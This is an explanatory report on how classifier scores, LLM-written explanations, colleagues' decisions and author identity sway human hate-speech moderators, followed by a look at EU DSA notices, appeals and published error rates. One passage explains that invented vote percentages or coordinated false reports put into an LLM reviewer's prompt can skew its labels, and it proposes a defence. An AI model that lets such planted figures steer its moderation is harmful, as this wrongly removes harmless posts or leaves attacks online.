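In the worked example, a reviewer with a 10% error rate wrongly removed 997 harmless posts. If the same reviewer accepts the classifier's verdict unchecked for one post in five, wrongful removals rise to about 2,792 and precision falls from 68% to 44%. The reviewer also removes slightly more of the hateful posts, 2,208 instead of 2,160, because the classifier flagged every post in the queue as hateful, so accepting its verdict always means removal. Automation bias in this queue therefore harms almost only users whose posts were harmless.

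The closest experiment on hate speech used explanations. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 crowdworkers to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some saw only the tweet. Others also saw an argument by GPT-3, an early LLM, that the tweet was hateful, an argument that it was not, or both side by side. GPT-3 argued for whichever side the researchers requested, whatever the tweet said. These were the average ratings:

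| | No explanation | Why it is hateful | Why it is not hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful tweets | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

Reading an argument that a tweet was hateful made people rate harmless tweets as more hateful but didn't change their ratings of hateful tweets, which were already high. If a platform had explained its flags this way, it would mainly have harmed people who had written harmless tweets. But when GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its longer argument raised the ratings of hateful tweets by 0.43 and those of harmless tweets by only 0.09, which could be chance. The effect of an explanation therefore seems to depend on how the model writes it.

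In one tweet, the writer told someone to "ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. Three others, who read GPT-3's argument that the tweet made light of Nazi ideology, rated it 4, 1 and 4. A majority vote would have cleared the tweet in the first group and removed it in the second.

Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this probably overstates how much the explanations persuaded them. A tweet counted as misclassified if its majority label differed from the one it received without an explanation. A different group of only three people rated it each time, so some labels would have changed anyway. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who are not professional moderators often change their minds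 about a post without learning anything new. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of persuasion, because random changes tend to cancel out.

Showing both arguments barely changed the averages, though many individual tweets still changed label. The step-by-step version of both arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters did not scroll to the end. When the researchers excluded those raters, fewer labels changed. Balanced explanations may therefore protect users only if reviewers have time to read them.

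Professional moderators seem harder to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text only, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the roughly 18-second average, while showing the rule saved no time. Neither had a detectable effect on accuracy, even when the post was harmless or the explanation was wrong.

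The experiment is less reassuring for a real queue for three reasons. About 90% of the posts were hateful, so a moderator who agreed with every flag would have been right about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in five in the worked example. Calabrese and colleagues also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which contain mistakes. And most moderators hardly used the general rule. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it.

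Experiments on other tasks suggest that a machine's answer can influence people much more. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers marked themes in transcripts of community conversations, such as reasons for getting a COVID vaccine. When people worked without help, a majority of five workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When they saw the suggestions first, a majority chose 81% to 87%, whether or not they were told that the labels came from AI. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident but took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because they also had to answer a question about the suggestions.

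Schroeder and colleagues' results also bear on how companies test moderation systems. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. If Meta's experienced reviewers could see an LLM's decision while they judged a test post, their agreement with the LLM would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

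The layout of the review form can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong ones. Bonus payments made no consistent difference, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. The effect could differ for hate speech, because emissions tables have right answers that anyone can look up. Still, a moderation form that requires a written reason to clear a post but only a click to confirm the flag gives reviewers the same incentive to accept the AI's answer. A platform could make both answers equally easy at almost no cost.

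Hiding the verdict has a drawback if the software is less biased than the reviewer. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. The 50 participants tended to side with merchants in several situations. Half received suggestions that the researchers had written from real moderators' judgements but attributed to AI. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened or introduced a few. Because the researchers deliberately made the advice good, a platform could expect such a benefit only from a system it had already tested on the kind of post in question.

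No published experiment on hate speech appears to have directly compared showing reviewers a score, showing them an explanation, and having them record their own judgement before seeing the software's label. A bare score gives reviewers nothing to check against the post, so they may simply follow it, but nobody seems to have tested this. A one-sided explanation can mislead lay raters, but highlighted words helped professionals work faster without a measurable loss of accuracy. Recording a judgement first at least preserves the reviewer's own opinion and lets auditors count how often reviewers change their answer after seeing the label, but none of the experiments above included this step.

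*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explores an alternative in which moderators set conditions for trusting the model. For instance, they might trust it on explicit threats but not on posts that contain quotations. They would then not need to see the model's label for each post, but a poorly chosen condition could affect every post that met it.

Hiding the classifier's score doesn't fully hide its verdict, because reviewers know that the classifier or a user flagged each post in the queue. A platform could add posts that the classifier had cleared and no user had reported, without marking them, so that reviewers could no longer assume that every post had been flagged. Their decisions on the added posts would also give auditors an estimate of how often reviewers judge unflagged posts to be hateful.

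### Other reviewers' decisions

A colleague's decision can influence a reviewer in the same way a classifier's can. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% error rate, and the second and third copy the first reviewer's answer half the time and judge independently otherwise. The majority is then wrong about 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all three judged independently. In the worked example, this raises wrongful removals from 279 to about 818, close to the 997 for a single reviewer.

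This arrangement would look like an improvement in an audit based on agreement, because each later reviewer would agree with the first on 91% of posts, up from 82% when judging independently. Schroeder and colleagues warn of the same problem when several annotators see the same LLM suggestions. In their experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with them.

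A platform that already pays for several reviews of a post can easily keep reviewers from influencing each other's answers. It sends the post to each reviewer separately and reveals the answers only when everyone has finished. Reviewers can still discuss a split vote once the software has saved their original answers.

There seems to be no experiment on whether human reviewers follow one another's decisions about hate speech. The closest evidence comes from a version of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment in which the screen listed "Suggested tags" without giving their source. People adopted these about as readily as suggestions attributed to AI, so they would probably have followed a colleague's as well. But the task had no rulebook, and a trained moderator may defer less.

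*Hate Personified* (2024) added invented percentages of annotators' votes to LLM prompts about posts from HateXplain, and these influenced the models' labels. The paper warns that wrong numbers, whether accidental or deliberate, could therefore cause misclassification. A platform that tells an LLM reviewer how many users reported a post takes the same risk, especially if people have organised a campaign of false reports. The platform can avoid this risk by leaving the report count out of the prompt.

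### The author's identity

A reviewer who knows who wrote a post may treat the author unfairly, but may also need that knowledge to understand the post. Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment is the best evidence for the second point. They asked crowdworkers whether tweets were offensive to them personally and whether the tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect a language model had inferred, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third received encouragement to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the shares who answered "yes" were as follows:

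| | Tweet only | Dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The experiment covered 1,351 tweets in several dialects and toxicity categories, with five annotations per tweet in each group. "Yes" answers to the broader question fell by about three in ten when annotators were given information about race. Of the four reductions, only the effect of dialect on personal offence was too small to rule out chance.

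*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes this result as evidence that part of the racial bias in hate-speech data comes from the annotation, not the text. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't establish which answers were right. Some annotators may have recognised friendly speech that they had misread, while others may have excused abuse to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About 75% of the annotators were white, and they were asked about offensiveness, not hate speech. The result therefore shows that context changes judgements, and makes it likely, but not certain, that hiding context causes false positives.

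The case for hiding identity comes partly from studies of political bias. *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, by Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues, describes three experiments in which Americans moderated comments for what they believed was a real blog or forum. In the first, 223 supporters or opponents of abortion rights read 40 comments, 15 on each side and 10 on other subjects. Participants deleted more of the comments that opposed their view, even when those comments were courteous. People whose identity was closely tied to the cause did this most.

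Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, reports that Justin Huang and two co-authors found that volunteer moderators in more than a hundred Reddit communities were more likely to remove comments from the other political side. Huang said this was not limited to one side. The Reddit evidence is observational, so opposing comments may also have broken the communities' rules more often. Most Reddit moderators and all of Ashokkumar and colleagues' participants were ordinary users, not trained employees applying a company's policy.

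Hiding the author's name, as is often suggested after results like these, would have done little here because participants could tell from the comment itself which side it took. Hiding the name would help more with an ambiguous post, such as a joke about immigrants, that a reviewer might excuse from an ally and punish from an opponent. For openly political posts, a platform would need reviewers with different politics, or a check on whether individual reviewers remove one side's posts more often. Huang recommends such checks.

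Reviewers' beliefs about race can cause a similar problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found, in two online studies with politically and demographically diverse participants, that annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher for racist beliefs on a questionnaire, tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts written in African American English as more toxic than others did. A reviewer with these beliefs would therefore remove harmless posts by Black users and leave up attacks on them. Withholding the author's name and photograph would not stop this either, because the dialect is visible in the text.

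In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied Wikipedia moderators who could see both an editor's status and a classifier's verdict. The moderators were looking for damaging edits, such as vandalism, rather than hate speech. A tool placed coloured flags beside edits whose damage scores passed certain thresholds. Moderators could also see whether an editor had an account and had created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Newcomers and people without accounts cause more damage on average, so moderators watch them closely, and this scrutiny can harm those who mean well.

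The researchers compared edits just below a threshold with edits just above it, across 23 language editions. These edits are nearly identical in quality, so a jump in the number moderators undid must come mostly from the flag. The table shows the estimated share undone within 48 hours.

| Flag and type of editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
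| "Maybe damaging", account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging", account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging", account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the lower threshold, moderators undid about three times as many unflagged edits by people without accounts as by account holders. For flagged edits, the ratio fell to about 1.3, because moderators undid more edits by both groups but the increase was much larger for account holders. Flags widened the gap between editors with and without user pages, from under 2 percentage points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can make moderation fairer, but that the effect depends on which signal of status is involved.

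The jumps also mix automation bias, where a flag persuades a moderator that an edit is bad, with a separate effect, where it draws attention to an edit that nobody would otherwise have opened. At the "likely damaging" threshold, third parties restored slightly fewer of the undone edits by people without accounts (2.8%, down from 3.1%), which suggests that the extra removals weren't all careless. But those third parties may have seen the same flags and made the same mistakes.

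These results suggest that moderators rely more on an author's status when they lack other information. If a platform hid the classifier's score but still showed the author's photograph and past strikes, reviewers might rely on those instead. The platform should therefore consider the score and the author's details together when deciding what to show reviewers.

Hiding identity from the people who label training data may not remove bias from a classifier. The labelling tool for Wikipedia's damage scores concealed who had made each edit, but the scores were still biased against people without accounts. One possible reason is that the training data also included edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless, so an editor's status could still have influenced the model.

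### Rules or personal opinions

Whether reviewers need to know about a post's author depends partly on the question they have to answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions and researchers treat disagreement as information. In prescriptive labelling, annotators are asked to apply the same rule rather than their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should choose one deliberately, because datasets that mix them serve neither purpose well.

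A platform that enforces a written policy needs prescriptive labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a system meant to catch only explicit hate against sexual minorities. Annotators who followed their own idea of hate would also label implicit attacks as hate, and a classifier trained on their labels would flag posts that the policy allows.

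A precise rule also reduces the influence of a reviewer's politics or prejudices, but never removes it entirely. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts can disagree even when they apply criminal law. A rule can also spread a mistake more widely than reviewers' opinions would. Under a rule that a certain slur is always an attack, every careful reviewer would remove reclaimed uses of it. Opinions from the affected community are therefore useful when a platform writes or tests its rule, even if reviewers later have to set aside their own.

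Under Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs, a reviewer has to establish, among other things, the author's relationship to the group the slur targets, and hiding that information can make this impossible. The author's follower count has no bearing on the rule, so the reviewer doesn't need to see it.

### A reclaimed slur with and without context

In an invented example, 100 people post the same sentence, containing a slur for gay men, under someone's party photograph. Sixty are gay men teasing their friends, and the other 40 are strangers mocking the people in the picture. The rule permits the friendly posts and prohibits the hostile ones.

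A reviewer who sees only the sentence cannot tell these posts apart. Removing them all would wrong 60 authors, and clearing them all would leave 40 attacks online. A more experienced reviewer would do no better, because the text is identical.

Now suppose the reviewer can also see the conversation and anything the author has chosen to say publicly about belonging to the group. This information suggests friendly use in 90% of the friendly cases, but also in 10% of the hostile ones, because some attackers pretend to belong and some real members attack others in the group. If the reviewer clears every post that shows signs of friendly use and removes the rest, 6 friendly posts come down and 4 hostile ones stay up.

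The context also gives a prejudiced reviewer information they could use to discriminate against authors. For example, the reviewer might remove 30% of the posts whose authors appear to be gay, whatever the conversation suggests.

| What the reviewer sees and does | Friendly posts removed, of 60 | Hostile posts left up, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, removes everything | 60 | 0 |
| Text only, clears everything | 0 | 40 |
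| Text and context, no prejudice | 6 | 4 |
| Text and context, with prejudice | 22 | 3 |

Even the prejudiced reviewer makes fewer mistakes with context than either reviewer makes without it, 25 in all compared with 60 or 40. If the context were less informative or the prejudice stronger, blinding could be better. Showing reviewers an author's face or name without the conversation would be most harmful, because it could prejudice them while giving them little help in understanding the post.

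A platform can often show reviewers useful facts such as the message a post answers, whether the two users regularly talk to each other, and a note that the text appears to be in African American English. It can do this without showing the poster's name, photograph, location, follower count or strike history, which may include wrongful strikes.

Information about group membership is harder to handle. If reviewers relied on profiles, people who keep their sexuality private would get less protection than those who state it there. A platform also should not guess someone's race or sexuality and present the guess to reviewers as a fact. Sap and colleagues' dialect labels were estimates of this kind, but many African Americans don't write in African American English, and some people who do are not African American. The conversation is a safer source when it settles the question.

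### What a study is testing

People who know what researchers hope to find may change their answers to help or to look good. For instance, an annotator who realised that a study was about racial bias might become more lenient towards African American English while the study lasted. Researchers can reduce this risk by withholding their hypothesis until the end.

Ashokkumar and colleagues asked people about their political views and, two weeks later, invited them to what looked like an unrelated job moderating comments. Beck and colleagues left a week between their survey on attitudes to AI and the task of checking an AI's figures. Some participants may still have guessed the link, but these precautions make it less likely that answering the survey directly influenced their work.

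The purpose of some experiments is harder to hide. Sap and colleagues had to mention race to test whether mentioning it mattered. They gave each version of the instructions to a different group, so no one could compare them, but people who received the instruction about race could still have guessed its purpose. Calabrese and colleagues' moderators saw all three versions of the screen and knew the researchers were timing them. They may have worked faster or more carefully than usual, but this would affect the comparison between screens only if they treated the versions differently.

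No experiment on hate speech seems to have measured how much such knowledge changes people's labels. The question also matters to companies, which run similar tests on their own staff. A reviewer who knows that a test will help decide whether an LLM replaces the team has a reason to find fault with the LLM, and an engineer who built it has a reason to favour it. The company can mix decisions by people and by the LLM, remove anything that identifies their source, and have auditors judge them all in the same way.

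### A staged review

A platform could combine these precautions by releasing information in stages:

1. The reviewer reads the post and the rule, with no score, earlier decision or information about the author. The reviewer answers separate questions about whether the post mentions a protected group, attacks it, quotes someone else or uses a slur, and then gives a provisional verdict.
2. If the post contains a slur, a quotation or a possible joke, or if the reviewer is unsure, the screen adds the conversation and any other facts that the rule makes relevant. The reviewer can change the verdict and notes which fact prompted the change.
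3. The software saves both verdicts and compares the final one with the classifier's. If they differ, a second reviewer starts again from the beginning without seeing either.
4. The platform acts only after this process, and auditors later examine how often reviewers changed their minds and for which authors.

The first reviewer of the comment about the bus would see a slur inside a quotation and might already clear the comment. If not, the conversation could show that the author was describing a stranger's insult. With a reclaimed slur, the first verdict would often be little better than a guess, but recording it would let auditors detect whether reviewers regularly changed "hateful" to "harmless" for white authors who quoted slurs but not for Black authors who did the same.

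An LLM reviewer could follow the same order, with earlier verdicts and vote counts left out of its prompt. The platform would need to run the two stages separately, because a model that receives the post and the context together cannot make a blind first judgement.

This design is based on separate findings, several of them from other tasks, and no published trial appears to have tested the whole design on hate speech. Reviewers who have already called a post hateful may defend that answer when they see the context. If so, asking for a judgement first would protect users from the classifier's influence but expose them to the reviewer's own first impression. It is also unclear whether context helps professional moderators tell friendly uses of slurs from hostile ones or just makes them more lenient towards both, and how well they would use it in about 18 seconds per post.

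A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning the same flagged posts to ordinary review, to staged review, and to reviewers who see the context from the start. Policy specialists and members of the affected communities would decide the correct labels without knowing what any reviewer decided. The trial would need a realistic queue in which most flagged posts are harmless, because reviewers' tendency to agree with the classifier does the most damage there.

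## Whether notices, appeals and published error rates correct the remaining mistakes

Even a platform that reviews flagged posts carefully will remove some harmless ones. A notice tells users what the platform did and why. It doesn't restore anything, but without one the woman who quoted the slur on the bus might think that nobody had replied to her. An appeal can restore her comment if she files one and whoever hears it reads the comment correctly. A published error rate comes too late for her, but it could show regulators and researchers that the classifier mistakes quotations for attacks, and give the company a reason to fix it for later users.

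### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires large platforms to notify users when their posts are removed, let them appeal, and publish error rates.

The first is a statement of reasons under Article 17. When a platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its own rules, it must tell the user what it has done, which facts it relied on, which law or rule applies and how to object. It must also disclose any use of automation, including whether software found the post. It doesn't have to reveal the classifier's score or the words that raised it, so the user who wrote the bus comment could learn that software had flagged it but not that the quoted slur was the reason.

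That disclosure would affect many people. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 923,388 removals for hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025, of which 453,083 (49%) were automated. Across all rules, 81% of removals were automated. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's claim that Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically in January 2025 therefore needs qualifying, at least for Facebook in the EU. Facebook also demoted 48,115 posts under its hateful-conduct guidelines, all but 26 of them automatically. Meta notes that a demoted post has not necessarily broken its Community Standards, so whether the post's author is owed a statement may depend on whether the demotion guidelines count as platform rules.

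Under Article 20, users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The right extends to people who reported a post that the platform left up, as heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* explains. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This requirement goes further than Meta's 2026 promise about disabled accounts because it also covers an appeal over a single comment.

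The Article doesn't specify how much that person must do. A reviewer who takes five seconds to approve an LLM's recommendation to reject the complaint might satisfy the wording. Because people readily adopt a machine's suggestions, such a review could add very little.

A user who loses the complaint or doesn't want to make one can take the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which charge users little or nothing. Platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith but don't have to obey their decisions. The user can still go to court.

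Article 15 requires public reports on moderation, including the number of complaints, the number of reversals, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which could reveal that a classifier works in German but not in Slovak. But Article 15 doesn't define accuracy. One company could report the share of automated removals it later reversed, a figure that would look better if fewer users appealed, while another could report how often auditors agreed with a random sample of removals.

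In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms and conditions rather than laws such as those against hate speech, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Formal reports that a post is illegal follow a separate route. On Facebook, a person reads every such report apart from duplicates, and the median time to the first action is 9.2 hours. By contrast, a user whose post is removed by software can count on a human reading it only after complaining.

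### The Commission's case on Meta's appeals

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta on April 30, 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to contest a decision. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists unnecessary steps, extra demands on users, and designs that could confuse or discourage them. The appeal form apparently gave users no place to explain their case or add evidence.

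Users' inability to explain their appeal is a serious defect for hate speech in particular, because the fact that decides a case is often not in the post. A gay man who had called a friend by a reclaimed slur could click a button to disagree with the removal, but could not tell the reviewer that the two were friends. The reviewer had roughly the same information as the system that had made the mistake.

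On November 30, 2026, the European Commission accepted Meta's commitments, made them legally binding, and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and the form will no longer urge them to consult a lawyer first.

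Easier reporting should bring more hate speech to Meta's attention, but it will probably also produce more mistaken reports. Lee and colleagues found that users disproportionately flagged posts describing experiences of racism. Meta could receive more such flags from spring 2027, and how many lead to wrongful removals will depend on its human reviewers.

The text box will help only if someone reads what users write in it. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Meta apparently automates its handling of complaints as well as its original decisions. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new attachments and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her group has recorded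 more than 700 reports from across Europe this year, more than 360 of them from EU countries. She says account holders describe their attempts at redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta in compliance with all the rules on reporting. It can open new proceedings, but none on Meta's moderation or complaints are under way. Other parts of the investigation continue. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) concerns scam advertisements, for which Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta has avoided a fine over appeals and has until the end of March 2027 to change its forms.

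### How often challenges succeed

Users in the EU have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. These figures cover every kind of rule and penalty, from deleted posts to closed accounts, so they don't show how people accused of hate speech fared.

For hate speech, the most detailed figures come from a settlement body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year from April 2025 to March 2026. These are the cases in which its staff could look at the content:

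| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Reported hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Post removed under any rule | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported post left up, any rule | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | under 150 | 35% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in nearly half of the hate-speech removals it examined, though with 77 cases, chance alone could move the figure between about 34% and 57%. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

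Most users who turned to the Centre never got a review of this kind. In 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre found for the user by default, without judging whether the post broke a rule. Counting these defaults as defeats for the platforms would raise the overall overturn rate (the share of challenged decisions that are reversed) from 59% to 88%.

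Suspended users fared worst. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Even when a platform cooperates, the Centre asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, so its review would miss any earlier wrongful strikes that contributed to the suspension.

The missing cases could also distort the 45%. The Centre can often follow a link to a post that is still online, but it needs the platform to supply one that has been removed. In around two-thirds of its decisions on removed posts, it never received the post. If platforms are slower to send the cases they expect to lose, more of their removals are wrong than the figure suggests. If the missing posts are mostly old ones that platforms failed to find, the effect could be small.

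A favourable ruling may also change nothing, because it isn't binding. Three civil-society groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over posts that platforms had left up. The Centre knows of only a handful of these in which the platform followed its recommendation. It has no consistent data on whether platforms restore wrongly removed posts. Decisions took 65 days on average, by which time a conversation about an incident on a bus would probably have ended.

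Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Hateful Conduct* charts how much content users appealed after Meta acted on it, and how much Meta later restored. The restored content includes posts that Meta put back without an appeal because it had noticed a mistake or circumstances had changed, so dividing restorations by appeals could overstate how often appeals succeed.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews only a small selection of significant and difficult cases, so its overturn rate is even weaker evidence about ordinary removals. It has more influence through its general recommendations, which can also help users who would never have written to it. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to implementing, or at least exploring, 80% of them. One concerned notices to users. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta now notifies users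 in almost every case when it restricts a post that a government has reported as illegal, after notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Appeals Centre's 45% error rate can't be applied to hate-speech removals in general. For each of the 77 removals the Centre reviewed in a year across all its platforms, Facebook alone removed about 12,000 posts for hateful conduct in the EU in six months. The users who brought those 77 disputes had noticed the removal, cared enough to object and heard of the Centre, which most users don't know exists. They probably had better cases than most, although some people appeal whatever they have posted.

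In the worked example, the platform removes 3,157 posts when one reviewer errs 10% of the time, and 997 of them (32%) are harmless. The overturn rate depends on who appeals and how well the platform handles their appeals.

| Who appeals, and how the platform decides | Appeals | Reversed | Overturn rate | Wrongful removals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wronged authors and 2% of others appeal. Appeal reviewers are right 90% of the time | 143 | 94 | 66% | 90 of 997 |
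| The same people appeal, but reviewers tend to defer and restore only 40% of harmless posts and 2% of hateful ones | 143 | 41 | 29% | 40 of 997 |
| 3% of wronged authors and 9% of others appeal. Appeal reviewers are right 90% of the time | 224 | 46 | 21% | 27 of 997 |

The error rate before appeal is 32% in every row, but the overturn rate ranges from 21% to 66%. A company could lower its overturn rate by rejecting good appeals, as in the second row. A high rate can result from bad removals, careful appeal reviewers, or a form so tedious that only people with strong cases complete it. For the same reason, the doubling of YouTube's appeal success rate in 2020 couldn't show how many of its removals were wrong.

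Even in the first row, appeals correct only about 9% of the wrongful removals. Engineers can learn from the reversed decisions. But if people who write in minority dialects seldom appeal because they expect to lose, those decisions will include few of the posts that classifiers misjudge most often.

The two hate-speech rates in the Centre's report show that platforms both leave up hate speech and remove posts they shouldn't, but not which mistake is more common. The Centre overruled platforms in 70% of disputes over reported posts and 45% of those over removed posts, but different kinds of users brought the two sets of disputes. Many of the disputes over reported posts came from organisations that specialise in recognising hate speech and choose what to submit. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, and the Polish association NEVER AGAIN won 64%. The disputes over removals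 came from users defending their own posts.

To estimate the error rate, auditors need a random sample of everything the platform removed, including posts whose authors never objected.

### What "less than 0.1%" leaves out

Meta does take samples, which makes its published figures more useful than an overturn rate. But the headline figure from Meta for the third quarter of 2025, that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, can't show whether a removal is likely to be right. Suppose that 900 posts in every million, or 0.09%, come down by mistake:

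| Posts removed, per million | Wrongly removed | Share of all posts | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 900 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 900 | 0.09% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.09% | 90% |

In each row, the platform could truthfully announce that it had removed less than 1% of content and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. It could say the same in the worked example with one reviewer, where almost one removal in three is a mistake, because the 997 wrongful removals are just under 0.1% of a million posts.

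Meta's precision figure, which indicates that about one in ten removals was wrong, is more informative. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, Nightingale reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. Together that is more than 570,000 a day, but well under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts on the platforms.

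However, Meta's precision figure is an average across its policies, and hate speech contributes little to it. Hateful conduct accounted for under 4% of the posts Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, while spam accounted for 46%. If the precision figure covers a similar mix, Facebook could report 90% precision even if half of its hateful-conduct removals and about 8% of its other removals were mistakes. Nothing suggests that the true error rate for hateful conduct is that high, but readers can't rule it out from the average alone.

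Precision is also narrower than the "rate of error" in Article 15. The Article concerns automated tools, whereas Meta measures removals by software and by people together. If a classifier got 20% of its removals wrong and reviewers got 5% of theirs wrong, the combined figure would depend mainly on the share of removals each made.

A company that already samples its removals worldwide could produce a separate figure for hate speech with little extra work. To estimate a precision of about 90% to within two percentage points, auditors need to label about 860 randomly chosen removals. Snapchat's moderators in the experiment by Calabrese and colleagues averaged 18 seconds a post. At that speed, one person could label the sample in under five hours. Two careful readings of each post and a tie-breaker would take longer, and a breakdown by language and type of decision would need several such samples.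 The company would also need extra samples of posts in minority dialects and posts that quote slurs, because a random sample of 860 might contain only a few.

### What explanations change

Experiments on notices and appeals have mostly measured how users feel and behave, not whether platforms correct more mistakes.

The early research looked at Reddit, where volunteer moderators explain only some removals. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. In a companion survey of 907 users whose posts moderators had just removed, 37% did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

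Neither study randomly assigned the explanations, so moderators may have explained themselves more often to users who seemed willing to learn. A drop in removals is also ambiguous, because it can mean that users stopped breaking the rules or that users whose harmless posts were removed stopped posting similar ones. For example, a woman who learns never to quote the abuse she receives will also have fewer posts removed, and this would appear in the statistics as a success.

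The study of 412 million Facebook comments by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues has a stronger design, because it compared comments scoring just above and just below a threshold. Deleting a comment, which came with a warning, reduced the user's later rule-breaking for longer than it reduced their commenting, which suggests that people adapted without leaving. But the study measured rule-breaking by how many comments the software later hid or deleted, so it too counted users who avoided the classifier as obeying the rules. It also couldn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion.

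In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) followed two Reddit communities for 13 months and found that users who saw explanations of why other people's posts were removed went on to post more than similar users who hadn't. Public explanations may therefore encourage participation, but an increase in posting doesn't show that the removals were right.

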